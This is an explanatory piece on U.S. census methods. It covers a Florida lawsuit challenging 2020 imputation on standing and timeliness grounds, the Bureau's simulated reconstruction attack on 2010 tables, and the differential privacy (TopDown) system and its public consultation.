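The plaintiffs could bring the case because of a law that Congress and President Clinton had agreed on during the dispute over sampling. Section 209 of that law, part of an appropriations act for 1998, covers the 2000 census and every later one. It allows anyone "aggrieved" by an unlawful statistical method to ask a court to stop its use. This includes any resident of a state whose representation the method could change, any member of Congress, and either house of Congress. Three judges hear the case and must handle it as quickly as possible, and the losing side can appeal directly to the Supreme Court.

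Section 209 sets no deadline for suing, so in February 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied a general four-year limit for claims under federal laws passed after 1990. It held that the four years began no later than 12 August 2021, when the Bureau released its data for drawing districts. The plaintiffs had sued on 15 September 2025, about five weeks too late. The court dismissed the case but let them amend their complaint.

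The plaintiffs argue that a six-year limit applies instead, and they have a reasonable case. America First Legal, the conservative organisation that represents them, points out in its *Jurisdictional Statement* that the four-year rule applies "except as otherwise provided by law", and that another law sets a six-year limit for "every civil action commenced against the United States". It concludes that the longer limit applies. The district court replied that the six-year rule is only an outer limit, and that the four-year rule is both newer and more specific to rights Congress has created since 1990. One of the three judges, Steven Merryday, sided with the plaintiffs.

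### The wrong kind of imputation

Two weeks after the first dismissal, the plaintiffs filed a new complaint that attacked the Bureau's statistical methods more broadly. They now mainly objected to what the Bureau called "whole-person imputation", in which it imputed all of a person's characteristics. It had done this for 10.9 million records. The plaintiffs said that the Bureau had added all of these people by statistical inference. If so, people added by inference made up 3.4 per cent of the count, about eight times the share that the Supreme Court had called tiny in 2002.

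The number does not measure what they say it does, because the Bureau's definition covers two different situations. In one, the Bureau did not know how many people lived at an address, so it imputed the number and then their characteristics. In the other, it knew the number but nothing else. If a neighbour tells a census taker that four people live at 107 Elm but does not know their ages or races, the Bureau imputes the details of all four. Without imputation, the census would still count four people at that address but would have no details about them.

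The plaintiffs say that the 10.9 million whole-person imputations in 2020 were nearly double the number in 2000, so there must have been more than 5 million in 2000. But the hot-deck method at issue in *Utah v. Evans* added only 1.2 million people that year. Most of the whole-person imputations in 2000 must therefore have been for people whose number the Bureau already knew. The plaintiffs can show that the Bureau lacked any details about many more people in 2020 than in earlier censuses, but not that it inferred the existence of 10.9 million people.

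The complaint had a related problem. Eleven of its paragraphs cited a Bureau assessment of imputation in the 2020 census, but the district court noticed that this assessment dealt only with characteristic imputation, which cannot change a state's population. The assessment stated that count imputation was outside its scope, which the judges found curious because the plaintiffs were challenging count imputation. The court also got the categories wrong when it described whole-person imputation as a form of count imputation, and the Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* made the same mistake. The Bureau had published its definition, but the judges and the lawyers on both sides failed to apply it correctly.

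The survey's figure also leaves out the 169,000 people imputed in group quarters, which the survey does not cover. No single published number here can be compared with the 0.4 per cent in *Utah v. Evans*.

### Did imputation cost Florida a seat?

Florida has a serious complaint about the 2020 census. The survey estimated that the count was 3.48 per cent too low, a shortfall of about 760,000 people. The 90 per cent confidence range was 1.98 to 4.98 per cent, and even the bottom of that range represents more than 400,000 people. Florida missed another House seat by 171,561 people, so an accurate count would very probably have given it the seat if the other states' totals had stayed the same.

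The plaintiffs had to show specifically that the Bureau's use of imputation had caused the loss. On 7 July 2026, the district court ruled two to one that they had not. Whole-person imputations made up 3.6 per cent of Florida's count and 3.4 per cent of the national count, so removing them everywhere would reduce Florida's share of the population and worsen its position. The court also looked at the 11 states with imputation rates of at least 3.6 per cent. Two had significant undercounts and three had significant overcounts, so a high rate did not seem to push a state's total in one direction.

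America First Legal objects that the court misunderstood the request. The plaintiffs wanted the Bureau to replace the imputed people with a proper count, including the people it had missed, rather than simply delete them. On the survey's figures, the census failed to count about 2 million Floridians correctly, while imputation supplied only 759,000 records to stand in for them. The plaintiffs also compare Florida with Minnesota, which won the last seat. Florida's imputation rate was 1.1 percentage points higher than Minnesota's, but its rate of missed people was 7.4 points higher.

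This is a fair answer to the court's arithmetic, but it weakens the claim that imputation was to blame. The comparison with Minnesota suggests the Bureau did a much worse job of reaching people in Florida. Imputation then filled part of the gap. The plaintiffs say the Bureau used imputation instead of trying harder, and that it cut back during the pandemic. It delayed mailings, postponed fieldwork, dropped an early round of follow-up visits and, they allege, told census takers not to knock on doors. If all this is true, the cuts to fieldwork could have caused both the undercount and the extra imputation.

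The same point applies to the plaintiffs' comparison with 2010. The survey after that census found no statistically significant error in any state's total, while the 2020 survey found errors in 14 states. Whole-person imputation also rose, from about 6 million records to 10.9 million. The pandemic is an obvious explanation for both increases.

The alleged cuts would matter more if a court considered whether the 2020 methods were constitutional. *Utah v. Evans* approved imputation where the Bureau had made every effort to reach each household, and expressly did not decide whether statistics could substitute for those efforts. The plaintiffs could argue that the Bureau made that substitution in 2020, even if it added few people. They also want the Supreme Court to overrule *Utah v. Evans* and adopt Justice Thomas's view that the Constitution requires a count without estimates.

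Judge Merryday thought the court should have heard evidence before dismissing the case. He complained that the majority had accepted the Bureau's account of its own methods, including its statement that it used imputation only as a last resort. The majority had also quoted a Bureau memo's statement that whole-person imputation had "very little impact" on estimates of net error. America First Legal says that this passage was about how to classify imputations. It also says, and is clearly right, that nobody could infer anything about Florida from a national net figure anyway, because errors in different states cancel out.

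Merryday's own opinion suggests that the judges could have used expert help. Florida's 3.48 per cent is the survey's best estimate of the error, and the confidence range shows the uncertainty around it. Values near the middle of the range fit the survey data better than values near the ends. Merryday mistakenly wrote that the true error was no more likely to be at one point in the range than at another, and that 3.48 per cent was merely the average of the two ends.

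Utah had a much easier task in 2002. The Bureau knew how many people imputation had added to each state, so anyone could subtract them and run the apportionment formula again. When they did, a House seat went to a different state. Florida's plaintiffs could do the same subtraction for imputed people in group quarters, but it showed that imputation had benefited their state. They needed to know what the 2020 census would have shown if the Bureau had reached more people in person, and nobody can calculate that from published data. A detailed record of a method lets outsiders test the effect of removing a step, but it is much less useful when they complain that the agency should have done something else.

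### Too early or too late

The district court also found that it could no longer offer a useful remedy. In 2002 the Supreme Court had assumed that the president and Congress would accept a corrected census report, because recalculating the apportionment would be mechanical and no election had yet used the original one. By July 2026, voters had chosen two Congresses under the 2020 apportionment, and 44 states had redrawn their congressional districts. The plaintiffs wanted the Bureau to account for 18.8 million people by direct contact. The judges doubted that the Bureau could find people in 2026 or 2027 whom it had failed to find in 2020, many of whom would have moved since then.

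The plaintiffs' other claims of harm failed too. They said Florida had lost federal money, but they did not show that the agencies running the programmes would change their payments if the Bureau published new figures. Donalds said inaccurate data had affected his work in Congress, but he did not name any vote he would have cast differently. The plaintiffs also argued that they should face a lower standard of proof because they were challenging a procedure, but the court replied that they had not identified any procedural rule the Bureau had broken.

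The dissenting judge thought the majority's ruling made section 209 almost useless. Congress had given the right to sue to anyone whose representation "could be changed" by a statistical method, yet the majority found that neither Florida voters nor a congressman could use it. He noted that people can sue over a few unwanted text messages. The majority answered, in line with Supreme Court precedent, that Congress can create a right to sue but cannot remove the constitutional requirement of standing.

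Merryday's most persuasive objection was about timing. He called the majority's approach a "legal and temporal trap", and the dates partly support him. The Bureau published the state totals in April 2021. In June, a federal court in Alabama rejected a challenge to another 2020 method as premature, partly because the Bureau had not yet released the data for drawing districts. The Bureau released that data in August, and states began redrawing their districts within days. But the estimate of Florida's undercount did not appear until May 2022, six months before the next congressional elections, and the Bureau's memo on whole-person imputation followed in July 2023. Anyone who waited for that evidence would have missed the period in which the majority thought a remedy was clearly practical.

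These plaintiffs, however, delayed after they had the evidence, suing more than three years after the Bureau published the Florida estimate and two years after the memo. A lawsuit filed in May 2022 would easily have met the four-year deadline and come before any election under the new apportionment. It might still have failed, since few cases reach a final decision in six months and the majority left open whether a court could ever order a correction after the first election.

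America First Legal has two further arguments against such a strict view. Utah had already redrawn its districts when the Supreme Court found that it had standing in 2002. And the Court decided the dispute over adjusting the 1990 census in 1996, after two congressional elections had used the unadjusted figures. Neither case is a perfect match, since Utah had sued quickly and the plaintiffs in the 1990 case had gone to court before that census took place. But both suggest that redistricting or the passage of an election does not automatically make a census case pointless.

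The alternative is to challenge a method before the census, as opponents of sampling did successfully in 1999. They had two advantages that later plaintiffs lacked. The Bureau had explained its plan in advance, in enough detail for an expert to project that Indiana would lose a seat, and Section 209 declared the plan for 2000 final and immediately reviewable in court. The district court said that the Florida plaintiffs should have challenged the Bureau's operational changes in 2020, as they happened. That would not have been possible for group quarters, because the Bureau discovered the 5,500 missing counts only during the delayed fieldwork.

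The Bureau's plan for the 2030 census, published in July 2025, includes count imputation. Merryday asked whether publishing the plan had started the four-year limit for filing lawsuits. If so, the limit would expire in July 2029, nine months before the census begins. If not, opponents may have to wait for the results and then find proof of harm before the first election. Publishing a method in advance gives people a chance to study it, but they also need to know when they can challenge it.

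The plaintiffs appealed directly to the Supreme Court, supported by Florida and Texas. The government asked the Court to affirm the dismissal, as did a retirees' organisation and two Florida students who had joined the case to defend the count. The students live in campus housing, and many of the organisation's members live in nursing homes and other group quarters. *NRF-Supported Voters Call on SCOTUS to Reject Conservative Legal Effort* (Pedroso, 2026), written for a redistricting group that backs them, presents the lawsuit as an attempt to force a new mid-decade census.

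The docket for the U.S. Supreme Court's *No. 26-205* (2026) showed no ruling as of 28 October, when the Court scheduled the case for the justices' private conference on 13 November. Because section 209 provides for a direct appeal, the justices cannot decline to consider it, as they do with most cases. The appeal concerns whether the plaintiffs have standing and whether they sued in time. If the Court affirms the dismissal on either ground, the Bureau will begin the 2030 census without knowing how much imputation the Constitution allows.

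## Adding noise to protect privacy in the 2020 census

The Florida plaintiffs also challenged the random noise that the Census Bureau added to its 2020 tables for places smaller than a state. The Bureau had also altered its data to protect privacy in earlier censuses, using a method it kept secret. It could publish the new method in full, but people who relied on its tables disagreed about whether the noise was necessary and how much damage it did.

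### Swapping households

In 1980 the Bureau protected privacy by suppressing, or leaving out, figures that described only a few people. This was awkward for people drawing electoral districts, because they need a figure for every block. For the next three censuses the Bureau used record swapping instead. It exchanged the records of a small share of households with those of nearby households that shared key characteristics, concentrating on households that stood out from their neighbours.

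Suppose the family of three at 107 Elm is the only Asian family on its block. The Bureau might swap its record with that of a white family of three a mile away. Both blocks would keep the right number of people, but the tables would put the Asian family on the wrong block. A reader who saw an Asian family in another block's figures could not be sure it lived there.

This protection depended on secrecy. If readers knew that the Bureau had swapped only 2 per cent of households, they could be 98 per cent confident that a typical record had not been swapped. The Bureau therefore never disclosed the rate or the detailed rules. Because of this secrecy, researchers could not measure the errors that swapping caused, so they usually ignored them (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022, *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*).

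### Rebuilding people from tables

The Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them for single blocks. But it released individual records for only a 10 per cent sample of people, without names, and gave no location more precise than an area of at least 100,000 people. The Bureau assumed that combining records into tables made people harder to identify. Its staff tested this by trying to turn the tables back into records, an experiment that Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*.

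Reconstructing a person's record from census tables takes a minute for one block in Yankton, South Dakota. One table shows that the block has a single resident, who is white. Another shows a white man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that nobody there is Hispanic. Combining the tables gives a complete record of the resident's sex, age group, race and ethnicity, which no single table contains.

A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. Census tables show that four were white, 12 were Black, none were Hispanic, and exactly one was a man aged 67 to 69. Another table, of white residents by age and sex, contains one man aged 67 to 69, so he must be white. Continuing in this way gives a full list of the residents' characteristics, and a computer can confirm that only one set of 16 people fits all the tables. Anyone who knows the man's name, address and age can then learn how the census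 recorded his race.

For the whole country, the Bureau used 34 sets of tables. It treated each published number as an equation and had commercial software search for a list of people that satisfied all of them. On 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one list was possible when ages were grouped into 38 bands, which were used because most block tables do not give exact ages for adults. An outsider could work this out from the published tables alone, and so would know which records were certain to match the Bureau's own file. That file already contained the swapped households, so a few of the records were deliberately wrong.

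The Bureau then compared its rebuilt records with the original census responses. Block, sex, exact age, race and ethnicity all matched for 46.6 per cent of people, or 91.9 per cent when age bands replaced exact ages.

These records still had no names, so the Bureau matched them to commercial databases containing people's names, addresses, sex and dates of birth. In its early results, the Bureau linked 45 per cent of the population to a name and confirmed 38 per cent of those links, or about 52 million people. The 2023 study confirmed links for 68.5 million. It also simulated an attacker who had accurate names, addresses and ages for the 276 million people whom the Bureau could reliably identify in its own records. That attacker correctly inferred the race and ethnicity of 208.5 million of them.

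### How much of this was guesswork

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had not compared its results with guessing. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people of random age and sex, then drew more random combinations of age and sex and found that these matched someone on the block 52.6 per cent of the time. Giving everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block would be right in 77.8 per cent of cases, so guessing could be expected to match all the characteristics about 40.9 per cent of the time. The Bureau's early figure of 46.48 per cent did not seem much better.

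The simulation is flawed, however, because it counts a guess as correct if anyone on the block fits it, so one person can make many guesses correct. If a block has one woman aged 50, ten guesses of "woman, 50" all count as matches. The Bureau, by contrast, allowed each real person to match only one rebuilt record. Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, explain that the simulation estimates the chance of finding, say, a 50-year-old woman on a random block, not how much of a block a guesser could rebuild.

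Even so, the critics were right about the headline figures. In its own comparison, the Bureau found that assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block confirmed 76.3 million people in the commercial data, more than the 68.5 million confirmed by the full reconstruction.

The Bureau's better argument is that the two methods succeed with different people. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7 per cent of residents identified as white alone in 2020. Anyone who guesses that a particular resident is white will probably be right, but the guess would be just as good if she had never filled in her form, so it reveals nothing from her answers. Guessing fails for people who differ from their neighbours, and those are the people the tables can expose.

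Abowd, Adams and colleagues looked at the 3.4 million people whose race or ethnicity was not the most common on their block, who were the only person there of their sex and age band, and whose block had only one possible reconstruction. An attacker with accurate names could link 2.4 million of them to a reconstructed record, and the race and ethnicity were right in 95.2 per cent of those cases. Guessing the most common answer on the block was right 2.5 per cent of the time, and guessing in proportion to the block's population was right 20.2 per cent.

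*A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published tables, so no single one proves anything. This objection is fair for exact ages and for blocks where several lists of people are possible, but it does not apply to the 97 million people on blocks where only one list fits the tables when ages are grouped into bands.

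The Bureau had found a real leak, but a narrower one than its early figures suggested. The 3.4 million people are about 1 per cent of the population, and the experiment exposed only their race and ethnicity, which their neighbours may well know already. Ruggles and Van Riper argue that census answers are not very sensitive and are often available from public records. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a critical history of census privacy, adds that there is no documented case of an outsider using census data to reveal an identified person's responses. The Bureau replies that a similar attack might expose same-sex couples, adopted children or tenants with more people in their home than the lease allows. This is plausible but untested, because the Bureau did not try to reconstruct households. But Title 13 has no exception for facts that seem harmless, so the Bureau had a legal reason to act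 before anyone was hurt.

It could have kept swapping and simply done more of it. The Bureau tested this on the 2010 data, using the same attack on the people who stood out from their neighbours:

| Protection applied to the 2010 data | Correct inferences about race and ethnicity, per cent |
|---|---|
| Original 2010 method | 95.2 |
| Swapping 5 per cent of homes | 97.4 |
| Swapping 50 per cent of homes | 77.9 |
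| The 2020 noise system | 21.8 |
| Guessing in proportion to the block's population | 20.2 |

Swapping the records of half the country's households still left the attacker correct about three-quarters of the time, and it made most statistics far less accurate than the new system did. Returning to the 1980 suppression rules would have removed up to 87.7 per cent of the block tables used for redistricting. These results strongly favour the noise system, but the Bureau designed both the attack and the defence, and someone else might devise a better attack.

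### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy turns the point about Lincoln County into a mathematical rule. Published results should be almost as likely whether or not the census contains a particular person's real answers. Let x be the census data, and let x′ be the same data with one person's record changed. M is the randomised method that turns data into published results, and E is any set of results it might produce. The method satisfies differential privacy if, for every such x, x′ and E,

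P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ E) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy-loss budget. The other number, δ (delta), allows for a very small departure from the rule. The Bureau set δ at one in ten billion, which is small enough to ignore here.

For the woman over 85 who is the only person of that age on her block, x contains her true answers and x′ contains made-up ones. If ε is 0, each result is as likely with x as with x′, so the tables cannot reveal anything about her or anyone else, which makes them useless. If ε is 0.69, e^ε is about 2, so no result can be more than twice as likely with her true answers as with the made-up ones. A neighbour who thinks she is equally likely to be Black or white could then justify odds of at most 2 to 1 after reading the tables, even knowing everyone else's answers.

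The word "budget" fits because privacy losses add up. Every noisy count uses some of the budget, and a more accurate count uses more. Once officials choose a total, they have to decide whether to spend it on, say, the racial make-up of blocks or the population of towns.

In June 2021 the Census Bureau chose an ε of 19.61 for the redistricting data, made up of 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing. According to *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census Results* (2021), the Bureau raised the total from 12.2 after users of its trial data asked for more accuracy.

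An ε of 17.14 is very large because ε is an exponent, and e^17.14 is about 28 million. The neighbour's odds could in theory go from even to about 28 million to one without breaking the rule. Ruggles told the Associated Press, in a story carried by News Center Maine, that the inventors of differential privacy regarded such a high value as "pointless".

He was right that the formal guarantee is weak. Differential privacy is attractive because it limits what any attacker can learn, even with methods nobody has thought of yet, but a limit of 28 million to one rules out very little. However, ε describes the worst case across all the published counts together, and a real attacker may learn far less. In the Bureau's experiment, the attacker did about as well as guessing once the noise was added. The argument that the noise protects people therefore depends more on that experiment than on the theorem.

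### From the nation down to the block

Adding noise to each block's figures and then summing the blocks to get figures for towns, counties and states would be simplest, but the noise would accumulate. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues give the example of adding noise with a variance of 1, which typically changes a figure by about one person, to each of the 5.9 million blocks that might have residents. The block figures would be very accurate, but the national total would typically be off by about 2,400 people. If the Bureau instead divided the same privacy budget equally among six geographic levels and measured each level separately, the noise in every figure would have a variance of 6. The block figures would be somewhat less accurate, but the national total would typically be off by two or three people.

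The Bureau's TopDown algorithm uses this second approach. It adds noise separately to figures for the nation, states, counties, tracts (neighbourhoods within counties), block groups and blocks. At each level it adds noise to both totals and detailed counts, which divide people into 2,016 categories by race, Hispanic origin, voting age and type of housing. In the final settings, states received 35 per cent of the budget for data about people, block groups 31 per cent and blocks only 4 per cent. These settings imply that the noise in each detailed block count had a standard deviation of about 3.2 people.

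The Bureau cannot put the noisy figures straight into tables, because some are negative and the counties in a state will not add up to the state's total. It corrects these problems in a step called post-processing. It starts with the nation, finds the set of figures closest to the noisy ones that has no negative numbers, and rounds them to whole numbers. It then keeps the national figures fixed and does the same for the states, which must add up to them, and continues down to the blocks. The result is a list of artificial people, from which the Bureau produces its tables. It needed this list because its existing software made tables from individual records and could not handle negative or fractional counts.

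The Bureau adds no noise to three kinds of figures. It leaves state populations unchanged because they determine apportionment. It also leaves unchanged the number of housing units on each block and the number and type of occupied group quarters there, because it already treats this information as public. It does add noise to the number of people living in those buildings. Since Florida's total was exact, the noise could not have cost the state a seat in the House, even if the plaintiffs in the 2025 lawsuit believed it had.

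### Why small blocks gained people

In a simpler system with only one figure per block, adding noise of −4 to the figure for a block of 23 people would give 19. Adding noise of −3 to the figure for a block with one resident would give −2. A block cannot have −2 residents, so post-processing would raise the figure to 0.

Now suppose the draws had gone the other way, giving the larger block 27 people and the smaller one 4. The larger block's two possible counts, 19 and 27, average to its true population of 23, so the errors cancel out. The smaller block's counts, 0 and 4, average to 2, which is twice its true population. The noise is as likely to lower a count as to raise it, but changing negative counts to zero makes small counts too high on average.

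Raising negative counts to zero adds people, and the algorithm has to subtract them from other blocks. Suppose a block group contains some large blocks and 20 blocks with one resident each, and that the noise is −3 for half of these small blocks and +3 for the other half. Raising ten counts from −2 to 0 adds 20 people. But the blocks must add up to a total that the algorithm has already set, so it has to remove 20 people from the blocks with counts above zero. These include the large blocks, whose counts were too high for the noise to make them negative and so were never raised.

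The same pattern appeared when the Bureau ran the final system on the 2010 census and compared the results with its confidential records:

| True population of block | Median error | Average size of error | Range containing 95 per cent of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | 2.7 | 0 to +11 |
| 1 to 9 | +1 | 3.3 | −5 to +12 |
| 10 to 99 | 0 | 4.8 | −12 to +13 |
| 100 to 999 | −5 | 9.2 | −30 to +13 |
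| 1,000 or more | −26 | 27.1 | −71 to +7 |

Blocks with housing but no residents gained an average of 2.7 nonexistent people, while a typical block of more than 1,000 people lost 26. An error of 26 is small for a block of that size, but an error of three may exceed the whole population of a tiny block.

The most racially diverse fifth of block groups lost an average of 2.9 people each, while the least diverse fifth gained 1.7. The Bureau had tried to reduce this kind of bias by settling an area's total population before its detailed categories. This cut the average loss in the most diverse fifth of tracts from 0.26 people to 0.04, but it made much less difference for block groups.

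Errors of this size should be compared with the mistakes a census makes anyway. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues cite a simulation, based on the 2010 post-enumeration survey, of the people whom the census missed or counted wrongly. That error averaged 5.4 people per block and the privacy noise averaged 4.8, so someone studying a single block had good reason to worry about both. For counties, the census error averaged 964 people and the noise 1.75, so a county official had much more reason to worry about a poor count than about the privacy system. The difference is larger for counties because counting mistakes build up as an area gets larger, whereas the algorithm controls the noise separately at each geographic level.

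### Effects on districts and funding

Electoral districts are built from blocks, so a district's accuracy depends on whether the block errors cancel out. The Bureau designed the system with this in mind, aiming to report the population share of an area's largest racial or ethnic group to within 5 percentage points at least 95 per cent of the time. It originally set this target for areas with at least 500 people. On the 2010 data, the final system met the target for towns and similar places with as few as 200 to 249 people, and for block groups with 450 to 499.

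Average errors can obscure problems in particular districts. In *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) ran redistricting simulations on the Bureau's trial data and on the published 2010 figures, assuming that mapmakers would use the noisy figures without adjusting for the noise. In some cases, the two versions produced different numbers of districts with a majority of minority residents. Such districts matter in lawsuits under the Voting Rights Act, which prohibits racial discrimination in elections. The noise also changed predictions of individual voters' race, which experts use as evidence in these cases, and they thought this might particularly affect disputes over local offices. The paper came out in May 2021, before the Bureau raised the privacy budget, reducing the noise, so it probably overstates the problems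 in the final data.

In *Census TopDown*, Cohen, Duchin and colleagues (2022) reached more reassuring conclusions. They studied TopDown and ToyDown, their own simplified version of it, mainly on 2010 data for Texas, and found little threat to population balance between districts or to the detection of racially polarised voting. They needed individual records, which the Bureau keeps confidential, so they used records reconstructed from the published tables by the same technique that had alarmed the Bureau and led it to adopt TopDown.

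In the most extensive comparison, *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2024) generated millions of possible maps for state legislatures and compared the official 2010 figures with the trial data. They found that legal thresholds can amplify the noise. If a group makes up 50.1 per cent of a district in one version and 49.9 per cent in the other, it loses its majority even though the figures barely differ. Alabama had claimed in court that differential privacy "inhibits a State's right to draw fair lines". Cianfarani and Cohen concluded that this claim lacked support, at least for state legislatures.

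The difference in district size helps reconcile these findings. State legislative districts contain many blocks, so most of the noise cancels out, and only districts close to a legal threshold are likely to be affected. A ward for a small-town council may contain just a few blocks, so less of the noise is likely to cancel. The concern that Kenny and colleagues raised about local offices is therefore the most likely to still apply under the larger budget.

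The noise can also affect funding, because some grants depend on population figures for small areas. In a 2022 study of federal school funding, Steed and colleagues found that ordinary errors in the data had a larger effect than the privacy noise. Removing the noise would therefore leave most of the problem in place for a school district that receives too little money.

### What outsiders could check

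The Bureau could not have published its swapping rules without helping attackers undo the swaps. It could publish its differential privacy method because the guarantee holds even if an attacker knows everything except the random draws. In September 2021 the Bureau released the full code and settings for the redistricting data. Outsiders had not been able to inspect or run the swapping method, but they could now see how the Bureau had divided the privacy budget between states and blocks, and they could run the new method on their own data.

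Outside researchers had to compare the Bureau's trial data with the published 2010 tables, which already contained swapped households. If the number of Asian residents on a block differed between the two, either the new noise or the old swapping might have caused the difference. Only the Bureau could compare both with the original responses.

Post-processing also removed much of the benefit of publishing the method. Before that step, the error in a figure is easy to describe. Suppose the noisy count of some group on a block is −2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3.2. About 95 per cent of noise values fall within 6.3 of zero, so the true count is probably no higher than 4. A researcher can use this figure even though a true count can't be negative, and can average many such figures without introducing bias.

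In the published table, the same count might be 0. The reader cannot tell whether the noisy count was −2, −9, or a 1 that the algorithm lowered to make the block group add up. After this adjustment, the size of the error depends on the true figures for that block and the blocks around it, which are confidential. No formula gives a margin of error, even to someone who has read all the code. The best available substitute is the average error for similar blocks in the 2010 trial.

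The Bureau could avoid this problem by publishing the noisy figures alongside the finished tables. This would not use any more of the privacy budget, which already covers every noisy figure the algorithm produces. Whether the Bureau should release them became a separate dispute.

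## Public consultation on the noise system and the 2026 ban

The request for the noisy figures came late in a long public consultation. From 2018, the Census Bureau showed outsiders far more of its new privacy system than of any earlier one and repeatedly asked for their comments. Many of them ended up trusting the Bureau less. In June 2026, the Department of Commerce banned the method and every other form of noise without consulting the public.

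### What the Bureau opened up

When the Bureau announced in 2018 that it would adopt differential privacy, it also published a Federal Register notice asking people which census figures they used and why. It wanted to know where accuracy mattered most, because every published figure would use up some of the privacy budget. Many users read the notice as a warning that they were about to lose data, and replied that they needed all of it.

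The Bureau also published the system's source code. This suited computer scientists, but most people who work with census tables are demographers, planners or campaigners, and they wanted to see how the noise would affect places they knew. The Bureau therefore ran the new system on the 2010 census and released the output as demonstration data. A county planner could then compare a town's figures in the demonstration data with those in the published 2010 tables. Abdu, Chambers and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens*, count six of these releases by 2021 and also list workshops, consultations with tribal leaders, webinars, handbooks and videos for beginners.

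The consultation's one clear success was exposing a serious fault more than a year before the Bureau released any 2020 tables for drawing districts. At a National Academies committee meeting in December 2019, outside users compared what they had found in the first demonstration data. They showed that post-processing, the step that removes negative counts, was adding people to sparsely populated places. The Bureau's own scientists wrote of "unacceptable and problematic data biases and distortions" and changed the structure of the system. Users' complaints about accuracy later persuaded the Bureau to raise the privacy budget also.

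The Bureau never opened the decision to use differential privacy to comment. It treated the choice as a legal duty because it thought Title 13 required it to guard against the kind of attack it had simulated. Outsiders could argue about how much noise to add and where, but they could not properly compare the new system with the old one because the details of swapping were still secret.

The Bureau also did not restore the exact figures that users had lost. In 2000 and 2010, it published each block's total population and voting-age population as counted and altered only other details. In 2020, it added noise to the population of every area smaller than a state. The National Congress of American Indians, which represents tribal governments, asked the Bureau to leave the state-level figures for tribal areas unaltered, and the Bureau refused.

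The Bureau had a technical case for refusing, since each exact figure weakens the privacy guarantee, but it explained this inconsistently. Abdu and colleagues found one official statement that exact figures "eat" the privacy budget and another that they violate the central promise of the method. A tribal leader could hardly tell from these statements whether the request would use up much of the privacy budget or was impossible to grant. In July 2022 the Congress wrote to the Bureau asking it to avoid jargon. It complained that earlier sessions had been "at far too high literacy levels for a lay audience" and had not been meaningful consultation.

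### The noisy files and Alabama's lawsuit

In 2021 more than 50 researchers, technologists and city officials asked the Bureau to publish the "noisy measurement files", which contain the figures before post-processing, so that users could calculate margins of error. The Bureau refused a freedom-of-information request for the files, partly because it thought a second version of the census would confuse the public. Some lawyers shared this worry. States draw districts assuming that everyone uses the same population figures, and opponents of a map might have gone to court with rival figures that gave some blocks a population of −2.

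The Bureau was trying to protect confidence in the census, but its refusal lost it some of its likeliest supporters. The people asking included experts in differential privacy, the outsiders best able to defend the system. They trusted the noise itself but could not check what post-processing had done to it, so they would not fully endorse the result.

The Bureau could have given a better reason. Its main evidence that the system protected people was a simulated attack on finished tables, which does not show what an attacker could do with the more detailed noisy files. A second experiment might have answered that question. The Bureau released the noisy files for its 2010 demonstration data in April 2023, after states had already held a congressional election in districts drawn from the finished 2020 tables.

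Alabama had already sued the Department of Commerce and the Bureau in March 2021, five months before the redistricting data came out. It alleged that the Bureau had "manipulated" and "intentionally skewed" the figures it would give to states. The evidence included outside analyses of the demonstration data, and their results differed from the Bureau's internal findings. One likely reason is that outsiders had only the swapped 2010 tables for comparison, while the Bureau had the original responses. In June, the court ruled for the government on procedural grounds without deciding whose figures were better.

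The dispute over the right comparison continued outside court. After the hearing, Kenny and colleagues published their simulations of the noise's effect on redistricting. Other researchers, including some at the same university, objected that the 2010 tables did not give the true counts either. Some critics called the noise a Trump administration scheme to manipulate federal funding, while others called it a Democratic scheme to undermine that administration.

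### Why openness did not bring trust

Abdu and colleagues explain the failure by tracing everything that changed when the Bureau gave up swapping. They use a "handoff" model, which co-author Deirdre Mulligan had developed with Helen Nissenbaum for cases where one part of a system takes over a job from another. For example, when phone makers introduced passcodes and then fingerprint checks, the job was still to keep strangers out, but the change gave users and developers new roles and created new threats to privacy.

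The Bureau's new system also had the same job as the old one, keeping answers confidential. But computer scientists took over much of the work from statisticians, and a few abstract decisions, above all the size of epsilon, replaced many small ones about which records to swap. The Bureau also stopped treating block populations as figures that had to be exact, which was a judgement about whose numbers matter most, even though it looks like a technical adjustment. The first lesson Abdu and colleagues draw is that tracing a handoff in this way can expose such judgements.

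Their next lesson is that officials should consult people about values and policy as well as technical settings. The Bureau presented epsilon as a dial with privacy at one end and accuracy at the other, which drew attention away from its other decisions. Someone who thought tribal areas deserved the same exactness as states was making a political claim that no setting of epsilon would have satisfied.

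The third lesson concerns the demonstration data and handbooks, which Abdu and colleagues call "boundary objects" because groups with different aims and knowledge can all use them. They argue that such objects work only if each group has an expert it trusts to explain them. A city with its own demographer could test the demonstration data and report a problem, but a small tribe without one had to rely on the Bureau's explanation.

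Abdu and colleagues also draw on a different explanation, which other researchers developed from interviews and fieldwork among census users. The Bureau had altered block data since 1990, but many users did not know this or had never had reason to think about it. They treated the published tables as the truth, and the tables had served them well. When their analyses showed that the demonstration data differed from the 2010 tables, the Bureau replied that the 2010 tables were wrong too. It meant this as a point about method, but many users felt cheated. The researchers call the shared picture of the census as a neutral headcount a "statistical imaginary". In their view, this picture had supported public trust in the numbers, and the Bureau damaged it without having anything to replace it.

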